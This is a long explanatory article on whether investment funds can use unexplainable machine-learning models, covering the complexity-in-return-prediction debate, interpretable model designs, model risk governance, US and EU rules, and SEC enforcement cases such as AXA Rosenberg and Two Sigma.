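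By late 2024, AQR was using AI to combine and weight the factors it uses to pick stocks, a decision on which Cliff Asness used to have the final say. "It turns out it's annoyingly better than me," he said in Bloomberg's *AQR’s Cliff Asness Says AI Has Now Taken Over Parts of His Job*. In April 2025, machine learning powered about a fifth of the trading signals in the firm's flagship multi-strategy fund, and AQR was raising outside money for two machine-learning strategies, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025).

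With limited data, Asness told Bloomberg, "you still need some economic priors", meaning beliefs about what should work that an investor holds before looking at the results. With a lot of data, "you sometimes don't". His 2016 remarks are consistent with this, so he seems to have changed his mind only about which problems have enough data. He thinks the gain is worth the awkward conversations with clients after a loss.

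### Why Lueck refuses

Lueck won't back positions he can't explain, but he told the Financial Times that he found Asness "persuasive". One of his main reasons for leaving the fund manager Man Group in 1995 was to give investors more information about what drove the trading models, which he says were a black box at the time. He would also want to know what a model was doing with his own money.

He sees great opportunities in language models that organise data, run tests and prepare presentations. But he wants the researcher to think about what the research is for, rather than hand over data with the instruction "find me some relationships".

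He probably gives up less by refusing than AQR would. Lueck made his name in trend following, which buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling. The usual one-sentence justification is that investors herd into and out of trades. A trend follower can fully explain a position in copper by saying that its price has risen, even without knowing why it rose.

### Whether an economic story keeps out false patterns

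Both men treat an economic reason as some protection against coincidence, but how much it protects depends on when someone thinks of it. In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2019) warn that limited data are a crucial constraint on machine learning in investment. They ask researchers to state the economic reason before testing, because someone who has already seen a good backtest can nearly always find a reason for it.

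Suppose a firm tests 1,000 patterns, and 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones pass its statistical test. If researchers look for an explanation after the test, they find one for 90% of the real patterns that passed and 60% of the false ones. If they must write the explanation before the test, those figures fall to 60% and 20%. The firm then places equal, independent bets on every pattern it keeps. The bets on false patterns add volatility but earn nothing.

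| Rule | Share of kept patterns that are real, if 1 in 10 tested is real | Sharpe ratio (no story = 100) | Share of kept patterns that are real, if 1 in 100 tested is real | Sharpe ratio (no story = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story needed | 64% | 100 | 14% | 100 |
| Story found afterwards | 73% | 101 | 20% | 112 |
| Story written first | 84% | 89 | 33% | 119 |

Requiring an explanation in advance lowers the Sharpe ratio when real patterns are common, because the firm rejects too many real patterns whose cause nobody guessed. The requirement helps when real patterns are rare. Nobody knows how common they are, so Asness and Lueck could agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree.

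Even an economic rationale written in advance does not guarantee that a signal will stay profitable. Most published signals came with one, yet the typical signal in Chen and Welch's study has earned very little since 2005. The rationales may still have been right, because investors may have traded away some of the return.

### The case for very large models

The theory behind AQR's side comes partly from Bryan Kelly, the firm's head of machine learning. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better.

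Their best-known model forecasts next month's return on the American stock market from 15 variables, such as the market's dividend yield and its latest return. A computer draws a random weight for each variable, adds up the weighted values, doubles the sum and takes its sine and cosine. That gives two features. Repeating this 6,000 times gives 12,000 features, and the model learns a coefficient for each from as little as 12 months of data. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

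(1/T) Σ (Rₜ₊₁ − β′Sₜ)² + z Σ βⱼ²

where T is the number of months, R the market's return above cash, S the list of features and z a penalty on large coefficients. The strategy then holds the market in proportion to the forecast.

A model with far more features than months of data can give more stable forecasts than one with equal numbers of each, contrary to what traditional statistics would predict. With 12 features and 12 months, only one set of coefficients fits the past exactly, and these are usually huge, so the next forecast is erratic. With 12,000 features, infinitely many sets fit exactly. Even a tiny penalty on coefficient size then selects the set with the smallest coefficients, and the forecasts become stable again.

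A formula that Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, take from earlier statistical work shows how far the danger recedes. If the features are uncorrelated and have no predictive power at all, and the penalty is close to zero, the extra forecast error is

σ² / (γ − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of returns and γ, which must be above 1, is the number of features per observation. At γ = 1.1 the extra error is ten times σ². At γ = 2 it equals σ², and at γ = 1,000 it is 0.1% of σ².

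Stable forecasts aren't necessarily useful, but Kelly and colleagues also argue that thousands of features can approximate a curved relationship that a small model would miss. According to *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), the gains level off at about 10 features per observation in theory and 50 in practice.

In the version with 12 months of data and almost no penalty, the strategy's alpha relative to the market was 0.30 times the volatility of its unexplained returns, with a t-statistic of 2.8. Kaniel (2022), in *Discussion*, points out that the Sharpe ratio is positive even where the forecasts fit terribly, which looks like a mistake but isn't. If a good forecast explains 1% of the variation in returns, multiplying it by ten lowers its measured fit to −80%, because every forecast is then far too large. The strategy also holds ten times as much in every month, so its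 Sharpe ratio doesn't change.

### What the twelve-month model was doing

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found the result hard to reconcile with the data, because variables like the dividend yield change slowly and a model can learn almost nothing from one year about how returns respond to them. He showed that whenever a model of this kind has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training data, so the 12,000 coefficients reduce to 12 weights.

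Each weight depends mainly on how closely the 15 variables in a past month resemble their values today. Before a later adjustment, similarity is exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between the two sets of values, so it is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. In a 12-month window, the most similar month is usually the latest, so recent returns get the most weight, which makes the strategy a form of momentum. When the variables are volatile, the distances grow and all the weights shrink, so the strategy also holds less of the market in turbulent times.

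Nagel built the same thing by hand. His rule gives the latest month a weight of 12/78, the month before it 11/78 and so on, and divides the total by the variance of the 15 variables. Once he included this rule's return as a factor, the large model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9. (He did not rescale the returns as Kelly and colleagues had, which is why he starts from 2.4 instead of 2.8.)

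A t-statistic of 0.9 doesn't prove that the large model added nothing, but his test on artificial data is stronger evidence. He altered the market's returns so that gains tended to reverse, then reran the model. If the model was learning from the data, it should have bet on reversals, but it followed momentum as before and lost money.

This also undermines the claim, in an earlier version of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, that the gains came largely from a "remarkable ability to predict recessions". The strategy did tend to leave the market before recessions, but so does Nagel's hand-built rule, simply because it cuts its position when the variables become volatile.

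Other critics attack different parts of the study. Nagel summarises several of them:

- Jonathan Berk objects that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws of the features, which no investor could have earned.
- Daniel Buncic averages the forecasts across draws before measuring performance, and finds that more complexity no longer brings better results.
- Hasan Fallahgoul derives limits on learning which imply that samples this small can't reveal complex relationships.

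Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi are less hostile to complexity. According to the Oxford-Man Institute, a quantitative finance centre at Oxford, they find that complexity can help when the model has a proper penalty, but that performance falls as the variables get noisier. When a model includes only some of the relevant variables, it has a best size, and adding features beyond that can make the portfolio worse.

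Guo and colleagues offer the simplest explanation. They added an intercept, a constant that the penalty doesn't shrink, and centred the features on their averages. At the penalty Kelly and colleagues prefer, the strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of one that simply forecasts with the past year's average return. From 1931 to 2020 the model-based strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.45, against 0.43 for the simple average and 0.51 for holding the market throughout. After 1975 its ratio was 0.35, against 0.56 for the market. They also fed the model blocks of variables from randomly chosen periods, and the version with the correct data did no better than most of the scrambled ones.

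One measure of a model's complexity is how strongly its fitted values respond to the data. By that measure, a model with 12,000 features and a penalty chosen from the data typically behaved like one with about 2.5 parameters.

### The reply, and where the dispute stands

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from its effective complexity. They use this distinction to answer Buncic, arguing that averaging the forecasts of many small models creates an ensemble that is in effect one complex model, so the small models should be expected to catch up.

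The critics' accounts also don't fully agree. Guo and colleagues say the simpler rules others have proposed all draw on the historical average, but one of those rules, which uses only the volatility of the variables, had a correlation of just 0.42 with that average.

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, takes a position between the two sides. Whether a complex model beats a forecast of zero depends on the strength of the signal and the size of the regularization penalty. Below a certain penalty, the model can't beat that forecast, however strong the signal is. If the signal weakens after training, the model needs a larger penalty to keep beating it, and the weakening does more harm when the model has more features. With a penalty chosen this way, the model still produced a better portfolio than a simple strategy of betting on short-term reversals.

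Both sides now accept that a model with far more parameters than observations does not necessarily fail. The claim that such a model can learn to time the market from 12 months of data looks much weaker, mainly because of Nagel's artificial data. Neither point settles the choice for a fund that ranks thousands of shares using decades of data. Hedge Fund Alpha's *AQR’s Bryan Kelly On The Virtue Of Complexity* reports that Kelly was still arguing for bigger models at a 2026 conference.

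Nagel's method is useful to a manager who has to explain positions, whoever is right. It reduced 12,000 unreadable coefficients to a sentence a client can understand: "we buy more after good months, and less when conditions are volatile".

### Models that are readable from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a model can be accurate without being a black box. In 2018 her team entered a competition to explain black-box models of loan risk and submitted a model that needed no separate explanation. CFA Institute's *Machine Learning* (2021) recounts this and her advice to train a black box as a benchmark, then look for a readable model that comes close to it.

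Her wider argument is that when many models are equally accurate (the Rashomon effect), at least one is likely to be simple. A readable model also avoids the faults of after-the-fact explanations, because it is its own explanation. A fund's models often tie on accuracy, so a fund looks like a good candidate for using a simple one.

A small difference in predictive accuracy can matter more to a fund than to a lender. By a standard approximation, a strategy's Sharpe ratio equals the correlation between its forecasts and returns, multiplied by the square root of the number of independent forecasts a year. With 400 forecasts, a correlation of 0.02 gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and a correlation of 0.03 gives 0.6. The first model explains 0.04% of the variation in returns and the second 0.09%. A lender would call that a tie, but a fund using the second model would earn 50% more for the same risk.

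Several designs allow more flexibility than a linear formula while staying readable. An *additive model* forecasts

a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each f is a curve that the model learns for one feature. A manager can print every curve, and a share's forecast is the sum of the heights read off them. Some versions add a few two-feature terms, which the manager can draw as coloured grids. That addition matters here, because a purely additive model would leave out the interactions that earned money in Daul and colleagues' study.

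A *monotone model* restricts the direction in which its forecast can move when an input changes. For example, the forecast can never fall when a share gets cheaper and nothing else changes. The model may still be a large sum of decision trees that nobody can read, but the manager can promise the client that it will never lower its forecast for a share because the share got cheaper. The promise covers only the forecast, since the optimiser can still sell a cheap share as a hedge.

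*Relevance-based prediction*, which Megan Czasonis, Mark Kritzman and David Turkington developed, explains a forecast by the past cases it relies on. For a past case i and today's case t, relevance is

rᵢₜ = similarity(xᵢ, xₜ) + ½ [informativeness(xᵢ) + informativeness(xₜ)]

Similarity is minus half the squared distance between the two cases, and informativeness is a case's squared distance from the average. Both adjust for how volatile and correlated the features are. If a single feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and today's value is 1, a past month with the same value has a relevance of 0 + ½(1 + 1) = 1. A month with a value of 2 has a relevance of −0.5 + ½(4 + 1) = 2. The more unusual month counts for more, on the principle that extreme events contain more information than ordinary ones.

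The forecast is the average past outcome plus

Σ rᵢₜ (yᵢ − ȳ) / (N − 1)

where y is what happened after each of the N past cases and ȳ is its average. With every case included, this equals the forecast of an ordinary linear regression. The method departs from regression by keeping only the most relevant cases, which lets the relationship differ from one set of conditions to another.

A manager can then tell a client, "This forecast relies mostly on eight past months, and here is what happened after each." The client can disagree with the comparison, which is hard to do with a Shapley value. But the list of months doesn't explain why those outcomes followed, and someone has to choose the features and the cut-off. Nagel's warning about the 12-month model also applies. If the history is short, the most similar months may just be the latest ones.

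### What readability costs

The best-known example of a firm choosing readability comes from BlackRock. In November 2018 Risk.net reported that the firm had shelved neural-network models that beat others in tests, because its researchers couldn't explain the results to senior managers. The models dealt with liquidity risk, which concerns how easily a fund could sell its assets, so the episode doesn't show that BlackRock rejects unexplained models for picking shares. Caution makes particular sense for liquidity models because, while a return forecast can be checked against results every month, a liquidity model matters most in a crisis, and there are few past crises to test it on.

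Estimates of how much worse simple models perform at selecting shares vary widely, and some come from interested parties. In *Can Machines Build Better Stock Portfolios?* (2024), AQR reports that its complex models improved performance by 50% to 100% over a simple linear approach. The CFA Institute article says a readable model that learns simple investment rules does "almost as well" as the black boxes its developers tried, but the article gives no figures.

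Hindsight inflates many academic estimates. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid it in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* by training boosted trees on more than 18,000 signals built mechanically from company accounts. They compared their results with those of an influential earlier study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu, which used published signals.

| Long-short portfolio, before trading costs | Return, % per month | Sharpe ratio |
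|---|---|---|
| Published signals, equal weights | 3.27 | 2.45 |
| Published signals, weighted by size | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| Signals available at the time, equal weights | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| Signals available at the time, weighted by size | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The weaker results don't come from weaker methods, since Li and colleagues' own models reached Sharpe ratios between 2.35 and 2.95 with equal weights when given one of the published lists. Trading costs cut the two real-time returns to 0.73% and 0.25% a month. Neural networks did worse than boosted trees, and deep networks did worse than shallow ones, so the most complex models did not perform best.

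These figures limit how much performance a fund that holds mainly large companies could lose by choosing a readable model. If the machine-learning strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.30, switching to a readable model that only broke even would lower the ratio by 0.30, and switching to one that earned something would lower it by less. A fund that trades small companies could lose more, at least on paper.

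Live results are slow to show whether a black box outperforms a readable strategy. Suppose the readable strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and the black box 0.6, each has a volatility of 10% a year, and their returns have a correlation of 0.8. The black box earns 2 points more a year on average, but the difference has a volatility of 6.3%, so it takes about 40 years to reach two standard errors. Even if the black box had a Sharpe ratio of 0.8, twice the readable strategy's, reaching that threshold would take about ten years.

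Combining Rudin's approach with Nagel's is better for a fund than waiting. The fund builds the readable model first, trains the black box as a benchmark, and regresses the black box's returns after costs on the readable model's. If the regression shows no alpha, the manager has no good reason to use the black box. If it shows some, the manager can give the black box a limited share of the fund's risk and tell clients the size of that share before they invest.

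## Reporting to risk committees and regulators

A manager who promises clients to limit a black box's share of the fund's risk needs someone to check that the limit is kept. Inside the firm this is usually the job of a risk committee, a group of senior people who meet every month or quarter and can order changes, while the regulator checks from outside. Neither can go through thousands of positions, so both rely on the firm's reports about its models.

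### A fault the committee never heard about

The best-documented failure of this kind of reporting happened at AXA Rosenberg, a quantitative manager based in California. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates markets and investment advisers, investigated the case, and its *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) gives the sequence of events.

AXA Rosenberg's system had a risk model, an optimiser and a forecasting model based on companies' earnings and valuations. In April 2007 two programmers connected a new version of the risk model to the optimiser. Some parts of the risk model produced decimals and others produced percentages, and the programmers' code failed to convert them to the same scale, so the optimiser largely ignored the risks that many shares have in common, such as those from being in the same industry or country.

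A mismatch in units can make an optimiser understate a portfolio's risk. Suppose a portfolio has 15% volatility from common factors and 10% from events at individual companies, and the two are independent. Its total volatility is √(15² + 10²), or about 18%. If the optimiser receives the first figure as 0.15 instead of 15, it calculates √(0.15² + 10²), or about 10%, and could put much more money into one industry with almost no increase in the calculated risk.

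The firm had run simulations before the launch, but nobody independent had checked the programmers' work. An employee who was testing the next version found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it at once. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and leave the error in place until the next release, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011).

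On 24 September the investment committee approved a change to the risk model that corrected the error for American portfolios. Some members didn't know about the error or that the change would fix it. In early October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. Clients were complaining that their portfolios held too much in certain industries, and the firm blamed market volatility. The chief executive learned of the error in November, and the clients in April 2010.

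The firm's policy required staff to report any control failure that cost $25,000 or more. This failure cost clients about $217 million across 608 portfolios. To calculate that figure, consultants estimated each portfolio's extra factor exposure each month, what that exposure earned or lost, and the amount invested. Their method is close to ordinary factor attribution and didn't require them to explain any individual position.

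### What a committee should receive

*Model risk management* is the practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring models to catch their errors. Banks have done this formally for longer than most funds have, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), though written for banks, is a useful starting point for a fund.

The first item is a list of models, ranked by consequence. The guidance bases a model's importance on how much of the business depends on its output and what the firm uses it for. It treats complexity separately, as one source of a model's inherent risk. A fund should also assess importance and complexity separately. A neural network that supplies one of 200 features matters less than a few lines of code that scale the risk figures for every position. A committee that ranked models by complexity would have put AXA Rosenberg's scaling code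 last or left it out. The list should therefore include the connections between models, and note where several models depend on the same data and could fail together.

Each important model also needs validation by someone who didn't build it. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and asks that the people doing it have expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. At AXA Rosenberg, only a small circle around the chairman had full access to the code, and none of them had compliance duties. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve's guidance accepts other evidence, such as measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models. If a bank must use a model before validation is complete, it should warn users of the limitations and consider restricting the model's use. A fund could apply the same rule by capping the money that an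 unvalidated model controls.

The change log should record whether each change fixes an error and, if so, how long the error lasted and what it cost clients. AXA Rosenberg's committee saw the change but not the reason for it.

The log should also record retraining. ESMA (2026), in a briefing on algorithmic trading, lists it among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Each new version should always be compared with the last validated version. Suppose a fund retrains its model every month, each version's forecasts have a correlation of 0.98 with the previous version's, and the monthly changes are unrelated to one another. The correlation with the last validated version will be about 0.94 after three months and 0.78 after a year. A rule that requires a new test only when the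 correlation with the previous month's version falls below 0.95 would never trigger one.

An override record needs to include the position the model would have taken, so that the committee can tell whether the override helped. The record should also cover changes to limits. ESMA distinguishes a *soft block*, a warning that a trader may dismiss, from a *hard block*, which stops the order. In its view, a block that the trading desk can lift by itself is not a hard block, and any change to a hard block's settings should involve the risk and compliance teams. Firms should also apply size limits both to the whole order and to the small pieces an algorithm splits it into, since each piece of a mistaken order can be small enough to pass.

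Monitoring can easily produce too many alerts to be useful. If a firm monitors 200 features and sets each alert to go off by chance on 1% of days, it will get about 42 false alerts in a month with 21 trading days. At 0.1%, it will get about four, few enough that someone might investigate them. The committee needs to see the alerts that led to action and those that remain unresolved.

### One page for an imagined fund

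The fund with the short position in electricity company A lost 6% in March. Its risk committee might receive the following page at the end of April. All the figures are invented.

**Models in use, ranked by consequence**

| Model | What depends on it | Last independent validation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model and its link to the optimiser | The size of every position | February | Approved |
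| Additive forecasting model | 78% of the fund's active risk | November | Approved |
| Neural-network forecasting model | 22% of the fund's active risk | January | Approved, with a cap of 25% |
| Language model that scores earnings calls | Nothing yet | None | Testing only |

**Limits, changes and alerts**

| Item | April | Limit or trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest holding | 4.6% | 5% | None |
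| Loss if March's fall in cheap shares recurred | 2.4% | 3% | None |
| Fall from the fund's last peak | 7.1% | 10%, then half size | None |
| Correlation of forecasts with returns, average of 12 months | 0.01 | Review below −0.03 | None |
| Neural network retrained on 1 April | Correlation of 0.94 with the validated version | New test below 0.95 | Validated version keeps trading until the test is complete |
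| Share-count error in supplier's data | Lasted 9 days, affected 14 holdings, cost 0.02% of the fund | Any error | Fixed; decision needed on telling clients |
| Overrides | 2 purchases blocked during takeover talks | Any override | Cost 0.01% so far; portfolio manager's reasons attached |
| Unresolved alerts | 1, a feature outside its training range | More than 5 days old | Researcher to report by 8 May |
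| Replay of one old position from stored files | Matched | Must match | None |

The correlation of 0.01 is below the long-run average of 0.03, but the difference could be noise. The monthly standard deviation is 0.10, so a 12-month average has a standard error of about 0.03, and the trigger is set two standard errors below the long-run average. Printing the trigger stops the committee from reacting to noise and the manager from choosing a more lenient test after seeing the result.

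The data error may be the most important row, although it cost almost nothing. A committee that regularly sees small errors and what they cost will find it easier to deal with a large one, and staff will be used to reporting errors.

The page doesn't give a reason for any position. The committee could ask for explanations of a small sample, such as the five positions that grew most during the month, and check whether those positions make sense together. But the exposures are more useful for controlling the fund. In 2009, AXA Rosenberg's clients spotted the symptom, too much money in certain industries, without knowing anything about the forecasts.

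### What American rules require, and of whom

A firm that manages a fund in the US is usually an investment adviser under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which the SEC describes as a duty to act in their best interests and to disclose all material facts fully and fairly. Registered advisers must also have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act, and inadequate policies are themselves a violation. In its case against AXA Rosenberg, the SEC applied this requirement to how the firm developed, tested and changed its computer code. The Securities Act of 1933 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements in the sale of securities, even when they result only from negligence.

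These duties, as the SEC set them out, require a manager to make accurate statements about the model, but not to know why it holds a particular share. A manager who tells clients "we often can't say why the model holds a position" has told them something material. Managers should also be able to prove any claim that people understand and review every trade.

Banks have more detailed guidance. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for not following it, though regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. An independent fund manager has no obligation to follow it.

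The new guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI. If a bank's investment arm used a language model to score earnings calls and boosted trees to forecast returns from the scores, the guidance would cover the trees but not the language model. The regulators tell banks to rely on their general risk management for whatever the guidance leaves out. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the three planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

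The same bulletin withdrew a 2021 handbook for bank examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that handbook called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The 2026 guidance mentions interpretability only as one possible kind of evidence, so American bank regulators now ask for less on explainability than before.

### What European rules require

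ESMA published its non-binding briefing on 26 February 2026 to help national regulators apply existing law consistently. That law is binding and consists of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and RTS 6, a set of detailed rules on algorithmic trading.

ESMA interprets "algorithmic trading" broadly. Trading is algorithmic if a computer determines whether to place an order, or its timing, price or quantity, even when a person approves every order. It isn't algorithmic if a model only alerts a trader to an opportunity and the trader then carries out the trade without an algorithm. A portfolio manager who approves trades sized by an optimiser is therefore engaged in algorithmic trading.

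RTS 6 applies to investment firms and to direct members of trading venues. MiFID II generally exempts funds and their managers, so a fund that sends its orders through a broker may fall outside RTS 6. When one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it, ESMA holds the executing company responsible for compliance, and both are responsible if both are firms that trade algorithmically. The executing company may therefore have to answer to the regulator for an order while knowing less than the other company about why it was generated.

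A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. It must understand and control how the algorithm is designed, tested and run, and its contract should let it inspect test records and stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. This will be hard for a firm that rents a large language model, since suppliers rarely disclose how they trained their models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British regulators in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

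RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in contact with the people who know the details. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their decisions. Of the rules and guidance described here, ESMA's conclusion comes closest to a duty to explain a black box, but the document is non-binding and the conclusion covers only how AI affects decisions in general. A firm could probably meet it by clearly describing the features, the model's typical behaviour and the limits, without giving a reason for the short in A.

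Each year the firm must also assess its own compliance with RTS 6. The risk management team leads the work and senior management approves the result. In *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the law firm Macfarlanes advises firms to address AI specifically in that assessment. It also notes that ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of signals from neural networks and generative AI when they set their order limits.

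The EU's AI Act currently adds few requirements for trading. Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as some lending decisions. Trading is not on the list of high-risk uses, although the EU reviews that list every year.

### Britain, Singapore and the international bodies

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, issued principles on model risk for banks in 2023. The principles treat models that are hard to explain as more complex, which raises their risk rating and leads to more testing. For firms that trade with algorithms, Deloitte points to a review of trading controls that the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, published in August 2025.

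Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI. Through them, it asks firms to let people inquire about and appeal automated decisions that affect them. This helps a rejected borrower more than a fund's client. In November 2025 the authority also proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, which would include fund managers.

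IOSCO, the association of the world's securities regulators, produced a toolkit on AI in May 2026. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the largest economies, has worked in 2026 on sound practices for firms that adopt AI. Neither body has authority over fund managers, so their documents affect a fund only when a national regulator adopts them.

### Allowing models that nobody can fully explain

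Most of this guidance assumes that someone at the firm can understand the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a strict reading could rule out deep neural networks altogether. They also find it ironic that a model's lack of explainability raises its risk rating, which brings stricter requirements, including the requirement to explain it.

They propose a limited exception. A developer would first have to justify choosing a complex model by testing it against simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model performed "unambiguously and significantly better", the regulator could let the firm use it even though it fell somewhat short of the explainability standard. In return, the firm would accept frequent stability tests, some by outsiders, as well as closer monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions,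 and for uses with serious consequences the firm would have to be ready to stop it quickly. If a bank used such a model to calculate its required capital, the regulator could restrict the model to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the result.

They mainly argue that a ban also has drawbacks. If a complex model measures risk better, forbidding it leaves a bank with a worse estimate of its risks and its customers with worse service.

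The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks that a supplier's model isn't fit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. Japan's regulator is more lenient and accepts validation based on the best information available. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have also questioned whether complex models necessarily predict better than interpretable ones. Explanation methods such as SHAP can be unstable or misleading, so a regulator who accepts a black box along with explanations of it may be trusting both when nobody has verified either.

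For an investment fund, the proposal's weakest point is the performance test. It can take decades of live returns to distinguish a black box's performance from a readable strategy's, so hardly any fund could use them to show its model was "unambiguously" better. A backtest is faster, but the firm that wants the exception would run it. A bank predicting loan defaults has an easier task, because it can compare two models on hundreds of thousands of loans.

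The safeguards have limits too. A stable model can be consistently wrong, and circuit breakers that force many funds to sell on the same day could spread losses, as risk limits seem to have done in August 2007.

There is good reason to let funds use unexplained models, provided that clients know about them and the fund limits its borrowing. If a fund's forecasting model is wrong, the loss falls on clients who agreed to take investment risk, and it shows in the fund's value within days. An error in a bank's capital model is different because depositors and taxpayers may have to pay for a risk they never chose. This reasoning is weaker for a pension fund whose members never chose the manager.

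### The other American cases

Transamerica sold mutual funds and other products to ordinary investors, promising that quantitative models would guide the investment decisions. According to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors Relating to Errors* (2018), one inexperienced junior analyst at an affiliated company had developed the models, which contained many errors and didn't work as promised. When the companies learned of the errors, they stopped using the models without telling investors. The violations took place between July 2011 and June 2015, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Aegon USA Investment Management, LLC, et al* (2022).

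The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2018) notes that investors never learned of the analyst's inexperience. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Settlement Order Points Out Adviser's Failures in Reporting to Board* (2018) draws a lesson for boards. The SEC also fined two executives, one $65,000 and the other $25,000. The larger fine went to the former chief investment officer, who hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the models worked.

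BlueCrest, a hedge fund manager, moved many of its best traders from its main client fund to a private fund for its partners and employees. It replaced some of them in the client fund with an algorithm that copied certain trades of its human traders. In December 2020 the SEC found that the algorithm had earned less than the human traders, with more volatility. It also found that BlueCrest, which knew exactly what the algorithm did, hadn't properly told investors about it or about the private fund.

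In the SEC's two cases of March 2024, firms had advertised AI they didn't have. Delphia said it used its clients' personal data in a machine-learning model to predict which companies would do well, but it had no such capability. The SEC found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and falsely claimed to offer AI-driven forecasts.

Employees at Two Sigma, one of the largest quantitative managers, knew by March 2019 that too many people could change the settings of its models, but the firm didn't fix this until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. In January 2025 the SEC found that the changes had led to trades the firm wouldn't otherwise have made. Some funds gained more than $400 million as a result, and others lost about $165 million. The gains didn't excuse the firm, because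 they went to different clients from those who lost money.

### Whether a firm has been punished for failing to explain a position

All six firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested the findings at trial, but they still show what the SEC considers worth punishing.

| Firm | What the SEC punished | Payments | Would reasons for each position have exposed it? |
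|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | Hiding an error, false reasons for poor returns, weak controls | $216.8 million to clients; $25 million penalty | Only if they covered the optimiser's use of risk |
| Transamerica, 2018 | Untested models, and silence when it dropped them | $97.6 million to investors, including a $36.3 million penalty | Perhaps; independent testing was the surer way |
| BlueCrest, 2020 | Poor disclosure of an algorithm and a competing private fund | $170 million to investors, including a $37.3 million penalty | No |
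| Delphia, 2024 | False claims about AI | $225,000 penalty | Yes, because client data would have been missing from them |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | False claims about AI | $175,000 penalty | Probably |
| Two Sigma, 2025 | Leaving a known weakness in access to its models | $165 million repaid to funds; $90 million penalty | Unlikely; a log of changes would have |

In all six cases the SEC objected to concealment, poor controls or false claims, and in several to more than one of these. It punished none of the firms for being unable to say why a model held a position. Settlements are only part of the regulator's work, and a firm that can't explain its positions might have settled a complaint privately or changed its practices after an inspection. But these are the main American cases about investment models, and in the costliest of them people at the firm knew what was wrong.

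The SEC made AXA Rosenberg hire an independent consultant with expertise in quantitative investing to review how the firm told investors about its coding, reported errors and kept old versions of its code. It also required an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and regular reports to the board. It didn't require the firm to explain its holdings. The SEC fined Rosenberg himself $2.5 million and barred him from the industry.

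In July 2009 AXA Rosenberg told a client that market volatility had caused its poor results, although people at the firm knew that the coding error was part of the cause. The SEC included that statement in its findings. A manager who hasn't yet found the cause of a loss is therefore safer telling clients so than offering them a plausible story about the market.

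## Investigating a fund whose method is secret

AXA Rosenberg's clients could at least see their own holdings. An allocator considering a hedge fund often starts with only monthly returns and a presentation from a manager who won't describe the signals.

The manager has a good reason to refuse to disclose the method. Suppose trading on a pattern in share prices can earn at most $50 million a year in total, because the trades themselves push prices back into line. A manager who trades on it alone earns all $50 million for clients. If the method leaks and four rivals trade on it equally, each of the five firms earns about $10 million.

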